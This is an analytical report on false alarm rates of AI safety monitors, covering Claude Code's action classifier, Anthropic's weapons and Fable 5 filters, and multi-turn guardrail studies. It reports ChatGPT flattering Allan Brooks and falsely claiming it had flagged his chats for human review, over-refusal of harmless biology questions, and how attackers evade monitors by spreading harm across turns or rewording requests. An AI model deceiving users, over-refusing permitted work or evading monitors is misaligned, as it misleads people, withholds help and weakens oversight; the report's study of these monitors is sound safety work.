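Suppose each ambiguous passage sets off ten alarms on average before the user deletes it or starts a new conversation. At a per-turn rate of 0.05%, only about 0.5% of 100-turn conversations would then have an alarm, a tenth of the share expected if alarms were independent, but each affected user would be interrupted about ten times for one passage.

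The Claude Code monitor rereads the user's messages and the agent's actions before judging each new action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and calls for a person to step in, or ends the session if nobody is available. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three given actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. If one false alarm raised the chance of another to 50%, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. For the rule to interrupt harmless work only rarely, the agent's second attempt must therefore look different enough to the monitor. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative, but doesn't say how often harmless sessions reach either limit.

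Some monitors add up signs of risk as the conversation goes on. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tested several versions of such a monitor on ordinary conversations with 2 to 16 user turns. One version, with a threshold calibrated on a different dataset, flagged all 120 harmless conversations in the sample. Other versions, with thresholds from the paper's own benchmark, flagged between 0% and 20% of about 1,000 harmless conversations. A monitor of this kind can therefore do well on ordinary chat, but a badly set threshold can make it useless even when the conversations are short.

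### Harmful turns add up too

To keep the conversation false alarm rate C at 1% over 100 independent turns, a provider needs a per-turn rate p of 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01%. For a monitor with d′ = 3, this requires a threshold of 3.72, which lowers the hit rate on a single harmful turn to about 24%, from 75% at a per-turn false alarm rate of 1%.

A hit rate of 24% sounds hopeless, but a harmful conversation often has more than one harmful turn. If the monitor has an independent 24% chance of catching each of five harmful turns, it catches at least one with probability

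1 − (1 − 0.24)^5 ≈ 74%.

With ten harmful turns, the figure is 93%. The next table keeps C at 1% and varies the length of the conversation.

| Length | Per-turn false alarm rate | Hit rate, one harmful turn | Hit rate, five harmful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.1% | 46% | 96% |
| 100 turns | 0.01% | 24% | 74% |
| 1,000 turns | 0.001% | 10% | 42% |

Longer conversations need a stricter threshold, so five harmful turns are harder to catch among 1,000 than among 100. But if the number of harmful turns grows with the length of the conversation, the extra chances to catch one more than make up for the stricter threshold. With 50 harmful turns among 1,000, the monitor would catch more than 99% of harmful conversations.

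*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a biosecurity classifier on 90 harmful conversations of four turns each, in which the user spread the harmful request over several turns. The classifier judged each turn on its own. It had caught 51.1% of the conversations after the first turn and 97.8% after the third. If each turn had an independent 51.1% chance of being caught, the figure after three turns would be only about 88%. The difference is probably because later turns were more openly harmful. In one of the three attack types, the first turn was harmless scene-setting. According to the paper, an attacker could still escape detection by spreading the harm so thinly that no single turn crosses the threshold. Sequential tests, which combine scores across turns, address this weakness.

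Correct detections cluster for the same reasons as false alarms, so extra turns improve the monitor's chance of catching a harmful user by less than they would if detections were independent. Suppose half of the harmful users write openly and the monitor catches 45% of their harmful turns, while the other half disguise what they want and it catches 3%. The average per turn is still 24%. Over five harmful turns, the monitor catches 95% of the first group but only 14% of the second, or about 55% overall instead of 74%. The users it misses are mostly those who disguise what they want.

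A monitor with a 24% chance of flagging each harmful turn raises its first alarm, on average, at about the fourth harmful turn. That may be early enough if the harm builds up slowly, but it is too late if the first reply already contained what the user needed.

### When the harm is in one message

A long conversation gives a monitor more chances to catch a danger only if the danger recurs. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, sycophancy, the chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, appeared in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages. A monitor that recognized only one sycophantic message in ten would still have a 97% chance of catching at least one in a conversation that contained 35 of them. By contrast, the researchers confirmed only 69 messages in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or about one message in 5,700.

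If a user writes a dangerous message once and then changes the subject, a monitor with a per-turn hit rate of 24% has a 24% chance of catching it, however long the conversation lasts. The other turns only add chances for a false alarm. To catch 90% of single messages at a per-turn false alarm rate of 0.01%, the monitor would need a d′ of about 5. With a lower d′, the provider would have to accept more false alarms for this kind of danger than for others to catch that many.

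Correcting for length can even hide the one message that matters. To offset the extra false positives in long conversations, Phang and colleagues suggest an adjusted score for research on past conversations: the chance that K messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. If a conversation has N messages and m of them are flagged, the score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

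where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take K = 10 and a conversation of 100 messages. With one flagged message, the score is 0.10, and with 20 flagged messages it is about 0.90. The correction works well for a trait that runs through a whole conversation, such as sycophancy. It would also give a single, genuine statement of suicidal intent a score of 0.10. In the study's own data, the adjustment lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat but left the general pattern the same.

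### A million words with Allan Brooks

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks. A conversation that long gave a monitor many chances to notice a problem.

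Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that OpenAI's own safety tooling "repeatedly flags" ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming the user's "uniqueness". OpenAI developed these classifiers in its research with MIT and released them publicly.

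Adler ran the classifiers after the fact, so the percentages don't describe alarms that anyone received. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review, but Adler confirmed with OpenAI that the chatbot cannot do this. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the excessive validation, but that they weren't connected to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

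With detections in more than 85% of messages, a monitor wouldn't have needed a million words to flag Brooks's conversation. But it's unclear whether it could have told him apart from a harmless user. Landymore's account mentions no harmless conversations scored with the same classifiers, and a false alarm rate can't be calculated without them. Moore and colleagues had no harmless comparison group either, and they caution that the behaviors they counted are not unique to delusional conversations.

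Which kind of alarm would be usable depends on the missing comparison. Suppose the classifier for unwavering agreement also went off on 20% of ChatGPT's messages to ordinary users. A monitor that raised an alarm the first time the classifier went off would then flag 89% of harmless conversations within ten messages. A monitor that waited for 100 messages and raised an alarm only if more than half set off the classifier would almost never flag a conversation with a 20% rate, but would almost always flag one like Brooks's.

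If a chatbot ordinarily agreed with 80% of a user's messages, 100 messages would be too few to distinguish that rate from 85%, because chance alone would often produce a gap that large. With thousands of messages, chance would matter much less. But harmless users also differ, and a chatbot may agree with 85% of what some of them write about gardening. A longer transcript would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but the monitor would keep flagging those users.

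## False alarm rates measured in deployed monitors and tests

Published false alarm rates for conversation monitors range from 0% to 100%. The monitors differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from what researchers count and which harmless conversations they choose. All the rates Anthropic has measured for its complete systems in real use are below 1%. Academic tests, which mostly use simulated users or public chat logs, cover the whole range.

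### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

One of Anthropic's monitors stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues write that this increase and the computing power it needed made the system hard to deploy. Their replacement flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries.

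The trial was a shadow deployment, in which a monitor normally scores live queries without acting on them. The figure therefore probably leaves out what people do after a refusal, such as rephrasing the question and setting off the monitor again. It also covers only one kind of danger. If a provider ran five such monitors, each for a different danger, and their flags never overlapped, together they would flag 0.25% of queries. If turns are independent, they would flag 22% of 100-turn conversations at least once, compared with 4.9% for one monitor.

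The rate is this low because an alarm from the first stage, the probe, only triggers a second check. If the probe alone blocked queries at the same threshold, it would block about 5.5% of them.

The second look probably matters most to people like the nursing student. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two language-model classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

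The probe also faces the problem of repeated chances within a single reply. It produces a score at every token, and one alarm blocks the rest of the answer, so a reply of 500 tokens gives it 500 chances to make a mistake. To remove isolated spikes, the researchers trained it on the average of the last 16 scores:

average at token t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the average score over 16 tokens is above 0. If one harmless word scores 8 and the other 15 tokens score −2 each, the average is about −1.4 and there is no alarm. A passage in which every token scores 1 would still raise one. The live system uses a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number. In the paper's tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

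Training reinforces this by putting the most weight on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. A confident mistake anywhere in a harmless reply therefore leads to a large penalty, even if the probe scores the rest of the reply correctly.

### Claude Code's approval check

Claude Code's monitor approves or blocks the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the monitor's two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking." If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

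| | Harmless actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (n = 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code, and the overeager ones from real sessions in which the agent tried something dangerous that the user had not authorized.

The second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and loses about 11% of its hits. In the standard signal detection model, the first stage has a d′ of about 2.9 and the two stages together about 3.6. Under that model, if Anthropic had raised the first stage's threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, instead of adding a second stage, the hit rate would have fallen to about 59%, compared with 83% for the full system.

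The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false alarm rate is more precise because it represents about 40 of 10,000 actions. If the actions were independent, the true rate would be between 0.3% and 0.5%, but actions from the same session probably aren't. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that all 10,000 were harmless. If it assumed so, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

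It is also unclear which actions the sample includes. File reads and edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier. If the 10,000 sampled actions all reached it, the false alarm rate over everything the agent does is lower than 0.4%.

The monitor's false alarms also depend on its input. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands. Anthropic tried another version that received only the commands. That version missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

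After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the payroll company Gusto, a customer, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block.

The post presents this as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks." A count of blocks can't establish that, because it doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms. If the false alarm rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, a harmless session has a 10% chance of at least one block after about 26 checked actions. False alarms alone could explain the figure if Gusto's sessions are about that long. If they are much longer, either Gusto's false alarm rate is below 0.4% or the blocks are concentrated in a few sessions.

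### Tests on harmless conversations

Academic researchers more often measure false alarms per conversation, and they often choose harmless conversations that look dangerous. Both choices raise the false alarm rate. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a harmless dialogue as a false positive if any turn in it is blocked. To train and test their monitor, TurnGate, they generated 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. They made 20 dialogues from each of 400 starting questions, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

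Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor should read the model's reply before the user sees it. The same questions can be safe if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the missing details. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't tell these cases apart, so it has to block more harmless conversations or miss more harmful ones.

A separate experiment partly supports this. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested their own monitor, TrajSafe, and several others on 146 harmless scenarios that look sensitive. A language model played the user, following plans that averaged about four steps. The table gives the results with GPT-5-mini as the chatbot. Its last column comes from 132 harmful scenarios.

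| Monitor | Harmless turns with an intervention | Harmless conversations with a refusal | Harmful conversations with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| TrajSafe | 5.0% | 15.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, user's messages only | 5.5% | 21.9% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, user's messages only | 19.6% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, messages and replies | 4.2% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
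| Untrained monitor with written instructions | 96.3% | 26.7% | 9.9% |

When gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, could also read the replies, it intervened in far fewer harmless turns, and refusals fell from 53% to 17%, but it let through almost twice as many harmful answers. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, gained little from reading the replies of GPT-5-mini. With a weaker chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, it intervened in 9.2% of harmless turns, up from 7.3%.

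The first row shows that the chatbot refuses some harmless requests even without a monitor. Adding TrajSafe raised the number of conversations with a refusal by four out of 146. With the two other chatbots in the study, the increases were four and one. Differences that small could be chance, but the 41-point increase from gpt-oss-safeguard reading only the user's messages is too large to be chance.

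The table also shows that the alarm rate is a poor guide to how much false alarms affect users. TrajSafe and Llama Guard 3 intervened in about the same share of harmless turns, but refusals were more common with Llama Guard 3. When one of the open classifiers raises an alarm, the chatbot receives a warning that the content is harmful, while TrajSafe has milder options, such as asking about the user's purpose or steering the answer toward something safer. The untrained monitor intervened in nearly every harmless turn, but only about a quarter of the conversations had a refusal.

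Guo and colleagues don't report how many harmless conversations had at least one intervention. With a rate of 5% per turn and about four turns per conversation, the share could range from 5%, if the affected conversations had an intervention on every turn, to about 20%, if no conversation had more than one.

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are harder to monitor. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to detect harmful replies such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. It wrongly flagged 27% of 329 safe test cases. Each case was a simulated conversation in which the user tried to provoke a harmful reply, cut off just before the companion first gave one. Ordinary chats would presumably be easier to recognize as safe.

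The result does show that training affects false alarms. When the researchers trained the same model on whole conversations, it wrongly flagged 46% of the safe cases. Whole harmful conversations contain many harmless turns before anything goes wrong, and a model trained on them may learn to flag those turns too. Cutting each training conversation at the first harmful reply teaches the model where the harm begins.

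### The same threshold on different traffic

Liao and colleagues also tested their monitor on 1,391 real conversations with companion chatbots, 971 of them safe. They don't report a false alarm rate for this test, but the accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and the hit rate, imply that the monitor flagged about 8% of the safe conversations and 32% of the harmful ones. On the simulated test set, it flagged 27% and 74%. Both rates fell as they would with a stricter threshold, although the monitor was the same in both tests. It was also worse at telling safe and harmful conversations apart, with d′ falling from about 1.3 to 0.9.

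The July 2026 study *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports the largest shifts. The researchers set most thresholds to catch 90% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark. They then ran the monitors on about 1,000 harmless conversations of 2 to 16 user turns from ShareGPT, a collection of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the share of these conversations that two versions of the monitor flagged.

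| Training data and source of the threshold | Standard version | Version trained to ignore the type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with three types of attack | 20% | 0% |
| Benchmark with five types of attack | 80% | 100% |
| Five types of attack, threshold set on ShareGPT | 1% or less | 0% |

In the second column, the last two rows describe the same monitor with thresholds of 0.476 and 0.492. It flagged every harmless conversation at 0.476 and none at 0.492, because their scores all fell in a very narrow band just above the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, the monitor still caught every attack in the benchmark's test set. For the standard version, lowering the false alarm rate to 1% reduced the hit rate from 90% to 64%.

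The researchers chose the last row's thresholds on the same ShareGPT conversations they used to measure the false alarms, which makes the result look better than it would on new conversations. For an earlier version of the benchmark, the paper's text gives false alarm rates of 11.6% and 0% for the two monitors, but its table gives 0% and 60%.

Refusal rates can also be lower on live traffic than in tests. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for three earlier systems with a target of flagging 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's live traffic, the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. The first system refused live queries at almost twice the rate of the second, although both had the same rate on WildChat. The measurements probably cover different weeks and different Claude models, which may explain some of the gap.

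A monitor can raise more false alarms on text that looks safer. TrajSafe intervened in about 5% of turns in harmless conversations that Guo and colleagues chose because they looked sensitive. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it intervened in about 13%. It sometimes treated a clinical case in a medical question as a real consultation and advised leaving the matter to a specialist. The chatbot's exam scores barely changed, but a student using it to revise would have noticed the warnings.

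Claude Code's 0.4% false alarm rate may also have changed. The March figure comes from Anthropic employees using an early version of the monitor. Anthropic has since given the monitor more context and new rules, which reduced its miss rate on one set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. In August the company made the monitor the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Anthropic did not report a new false alarm rate in its August post, so it is unclear how often the current version blocks harmless actions by people outside the company.

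A provider can reduce this problem by setting the threshold on a sample of its own recent traffic and rechecking it whenever the model, the monitor or the users change. Statistical methods can guarantee a maximum false alarm rate, but the basic ones assume that future traffic resembles the sample.

### False alarms in longer conversations

None of these measurements shows how false alarms change with conversation length. The 0.05% rate is per query, and the tests that count whole conversations use short ones. The simulated scenarios average about four steps, and the ShareGPT sample stops at 16 user turns.

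Anthropic has published one result broken down by session length, for the detection rate rather than the false alarm rate. In a study comparing the Claude Code monitor with human testers, the monitor blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, and this share stayed the same in longer sessions. A monitor could keep the same detection rate and still raise more false alarms as a session goes on.

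Public datasets make the question hard to study. *Stateful Guardrails* tried to compare results by length on 1,800 labeled conversations, but every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one. A monitor could therefore separate the two groups perfectly just by flagging the longer conversations.

They then compared the attacks with ordinary ShareGPT conversations, also with three user turns. The simplest version of the monitor now did much worse than chance, giving the ordinary conversation a higher danger score than the attack in about 92% of pairs. One of its signals measures how far a conversation has moved from its first message, and harmless users often change the subject. Such a signal is likely to rise as a conversation gets longer, whether or not anything dangerous is happening.

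Another result in the same paper hints that length matters. The standard version of the trained monitor flagged only 1.8% of 222 ShareGPT conversations with exactly three user turns, compared with 20% or 80% of the sample with 2 to 16 user turns. But it is unclear from the paper whether these figures came from the same training run and threshold, so length may not explain the difference.

If a provider found in its logs that longer conversations were flagged more often, the increase could come from more correct alarms, more false ones or both. Harmful content may itself become more common as conversations go on. When Liao and colleagues tested ten chatbots with simulated users who tried to provoke them, the share of conversations with harmful behavior rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28% at seven. To separate correct alarms from false ones, someone would have to read a sample of flagged conversations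 at each length and count the harmless ones.

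## What false alarms cost users: refusals, weaker answers and leaving

A false alarm can leave a user with no answer or a weaker one, and it can interrupt work that was going well. Users who come to expect false alarms may also avoid certain subjects or switch products. Independent testers have measured how much worse the answers get, but the evidence that users avoid subjects or leave is mostly complaints and anecdotes.

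The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, expecting its monitors to stop a lot of harmless work.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations. To Fable 5, the version for general use, it added monitors for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. If a monitor raised an alarm in Claude's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and users saw a notice about the switch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers using the company's programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

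Anthropic launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked" (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026) and expected many false positives. It did this because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and such a person can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

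Complaints began at once, some from people who hadn't mentioned biology. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. His sessions switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn almost every time, even when the only user input was "hello!" and the conversation contained no code files or tool results. Stored memory, which Anthropic's monitors also read, might explain the alarms, but the cause is unclear. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* mentions complaints involving sheep RNA data, résumé editing and shopping lists.

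To count false alarms for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in the MMLU exam collection, asking each question separately.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
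| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The high-school questions that Fable 5 did not answer included one about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so it doesn't reliably estimate the rate in ordinary use. With only 15 questions per subject, the true block rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 80%, and the difference between it and the lower rate for virology could be due to chance. The gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

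Whether the giraffe block was a monitor error depends on what the monitor was meant to block. Anthropic had decided to block nearly all biology, so the monitor did roughly what its designers wanted. The student who asked the question still got no answer, and the block made nobody safer. A more accurate classifier would not have helped this student unless Anthropic had also decided to block less biology.

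### What the published percentages count

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false alarms from all the visible monitors. Developments Today reports that the same fallbacks occurred in 0.05% of queries.

The two figures could both be true, since a 0.05% rate per query gives about a 5% chance of at least one alarm in a session of 100 queries, if alarms are independent. But the launch post gives no rate per query, and the 0.05% may have been taken from the wrong product. Anthropic's earlier weapons monitor flagged that same share of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. That monitor looked for a narrow set of weapons requests, so its rate can't be used to estimate the rate for a filter that stopped almost all biology queries.

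Some coverage also mentions 0.03%, which describes a hidden safeguard on AI development.

| Figure | What it counts | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback | Fable 5's visible monitors at launch |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected | Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development |
| 0.05% | Queries flagged | The weapons monitor tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The alarms were concentrated in a few subjects, so an average over all sessions is a poor guide to a particular user's experience. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis, which runs ten tests of economically useful work, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the fallback rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on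 nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

### A lost answer and a weaker one

Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for the questions Fable 5 refused and once with each refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, which moved it from second place to 94th. So for more than a third of the questions, the user would have had a correct answer with the fallback and no answer without it. Across Vals AI's whole index, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%, so someone who looked only at those totals would conclude that the monitor did almost no harm.

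Opus 4.8 also does well on exam questions but falls further behind Fable 5 on long tasks, so exam scores alone make the loss from switching to the weaker model look too small. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks it completed without a switch, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where the monitor switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, the pass rate was 17.6%. Those were different tasks, so the gap between 17.6% and 22.8% may partly reflect their difficulty as well as the switch.

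In Claude's apps, one alarm can affect many turns, because the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Suppose a harmless conversation has n turns, each turn has an independent chance p of a false alarm, and the user never switches back. The stronger model answers turn k only if none of the first k turns has set off an alarm, so the expected number of turns it answers is

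(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the stronger model answers about 63 turns on average and the weaker model answers the other 37, even though each turn has only a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. With p = 0.05%, the weaker model answers 2.5% of turns, which is 50 times the per-turn alarm rate.

If users switch back, the same request may set off the monitor again, so Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests editing the earlier message. Someone 60 turns into a piece of work would have to find the passage that caused the alarm, which may be in a file or a search result, and reword it without losing what it contributed. The anonymous tester found that a block in automated work arrived as an error message, and warned that one such error in a helper agent could stop the whole job.

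### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that users could not see. If a request seemed aimed at building frontier language models, for example by designing systems that spread training across many computers, the safeguard would weaken Fable 5's answer instead of blocking it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage from the 319-page system card, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and a light form of retraining. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

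The backlash began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did for biology.

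The reversal risked more false alarms. Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target one more narrowly, "with very few false positives", according to its statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). A visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it. The company told Goldman that users "may experience more false positives" while it refined the visible version.

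The reasoning for hiding a safeguard is sound but limited. An attacker who sees every fallback can keep rewording a request until no fallback occurs. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, the attacker would succeed after about 20 tries on average and would know it. To make this harder, the provider also has to block requests that are close to the dangerous ones. When the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets 20 answers and can't easily tell which one is at full strength. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes the company saying similarly that a hidden safeguard is harder to "probe and work around".

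Harmless users can't tell when an answer has been deliberately weakened, which makes each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for a week and then blame the idea when the experiment fails. Hidden weakening also makes normal answers less useful, because someone who knows that one answer in ten may be deliberately poor, but not which one, has to check all ten.

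Hiding the safeguard also deprives the provider of user reports about false alarms. Anthropic asks users to report requests that it has wrongly blocked and uses the reports to narrow its monitors, but users can't report an alarm they don't see. Its claim of "very few false positives" would therefore have rested on its own tests, and Anthropic did not publish a false alarm rate for either version. Hidden degradation is better for harmless users only if it reduces the number of false alarms by more than it increases the harm from each one. Because that harm includes wasted experiments and general distrust, the reduction would have to be very large.

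Even a visible fallback to another model can be easy to miss. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

### From the July relaunch to Fable 5.2

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both new models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

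According to Anthropic, the new classifier added little direct protection in return for the extra false alarms. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. But the classifier was part of the company's response to the government's concerns, and nobody could use Fable 5 until the government lifted the controls.

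The same post describes Anthropic's "safety margin", which is in effect a deliberately low threshold. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now usually reach Fable 5, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. The nursing student revising for a toxicology exam could plausibly get either model, because the questions are both coursework and toxicology.

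An 85% cut can still leave many interruptions. Suppose a student's biology questions had all set off the monitor at launch, as the 15 high-school questions did, and 15% still did after the update. If turns were independent, a ten-turn conversation would have an 80% chance of at least one fallback. Because the app stays with the weaker model after a switch, Fable 5 would answer fewer than five of the ten turns on average. Anthropic hasn't published the remaining rate, so the real rate could be much lower.

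Anthropic updated its own apps and developer platform on August 6, but customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for the improvement. For a time, which model answered a harmless question could therefore depend on where the user asked it.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Some of that reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic began to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so some requests that had correctly triggered alarms under the old rules were now allowed. Elsewhere the post describes the 60% as a cut in false positives, but interventions also include correct alarms, so the two descriptions aren't equivalent. It also describes the earlier 85% reduction more narrowly than the August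 announcement did, as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

Even after the narrowing, Fable 5.1 hands over to another model for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weak points. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the version released in November, says the safeguards still send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

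### What the broad filter bought

Anthropic defends the launch by saying that a broad filter let it release Fable 5 early, and that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model for everyone by "weeks or months". This is a serious argument, because the early release gave programmers and lawyers a better model, while biology students whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got the model they would have had anyway if Anthropic had waited.

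The filter may have given people roughly 39 more days of access to Fable 5, if Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back until the retrained biology classifier arrived in August. That classifier arrived 58 days after the launch, and Fable 5 was suspended for about 19 of those days.

The comparison with waiting leaves out some drawbacks. A person who gets Opus 4.8 after an interruption is slightly worse off than one who chose it from the start, and Famulare had harmless sessions interrupted. Developers who hadn't set up a fallback got no answer, although they could have kept using the older model. These drawbacks seem small next to five weeks of access for everyone else, so the argument for a broad filter at launch is fairly strong. That argument weakens each week the filter stays broad, because the alternative is then a better filter rather than a delay.

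### How people react to refusals

Votes and experiments can measure how the typical user reacts to a refusal, which public complaints can't. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a trained classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, where the model lacked some ability. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than technical refusals or ordinary answers. The gap was smaller when the request was highly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

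The votes show that people dislike ethical refusals more than being told that a model can't do something. But they are a poor measure of how much harm a refusal does in normal use. Voters often see the refusal next to another model's full answer, which makes the refusal look worse than it would alone. The comparisons also include refusals of harmful requests, and a vote against a model doesn't show that the voter would stop using it.

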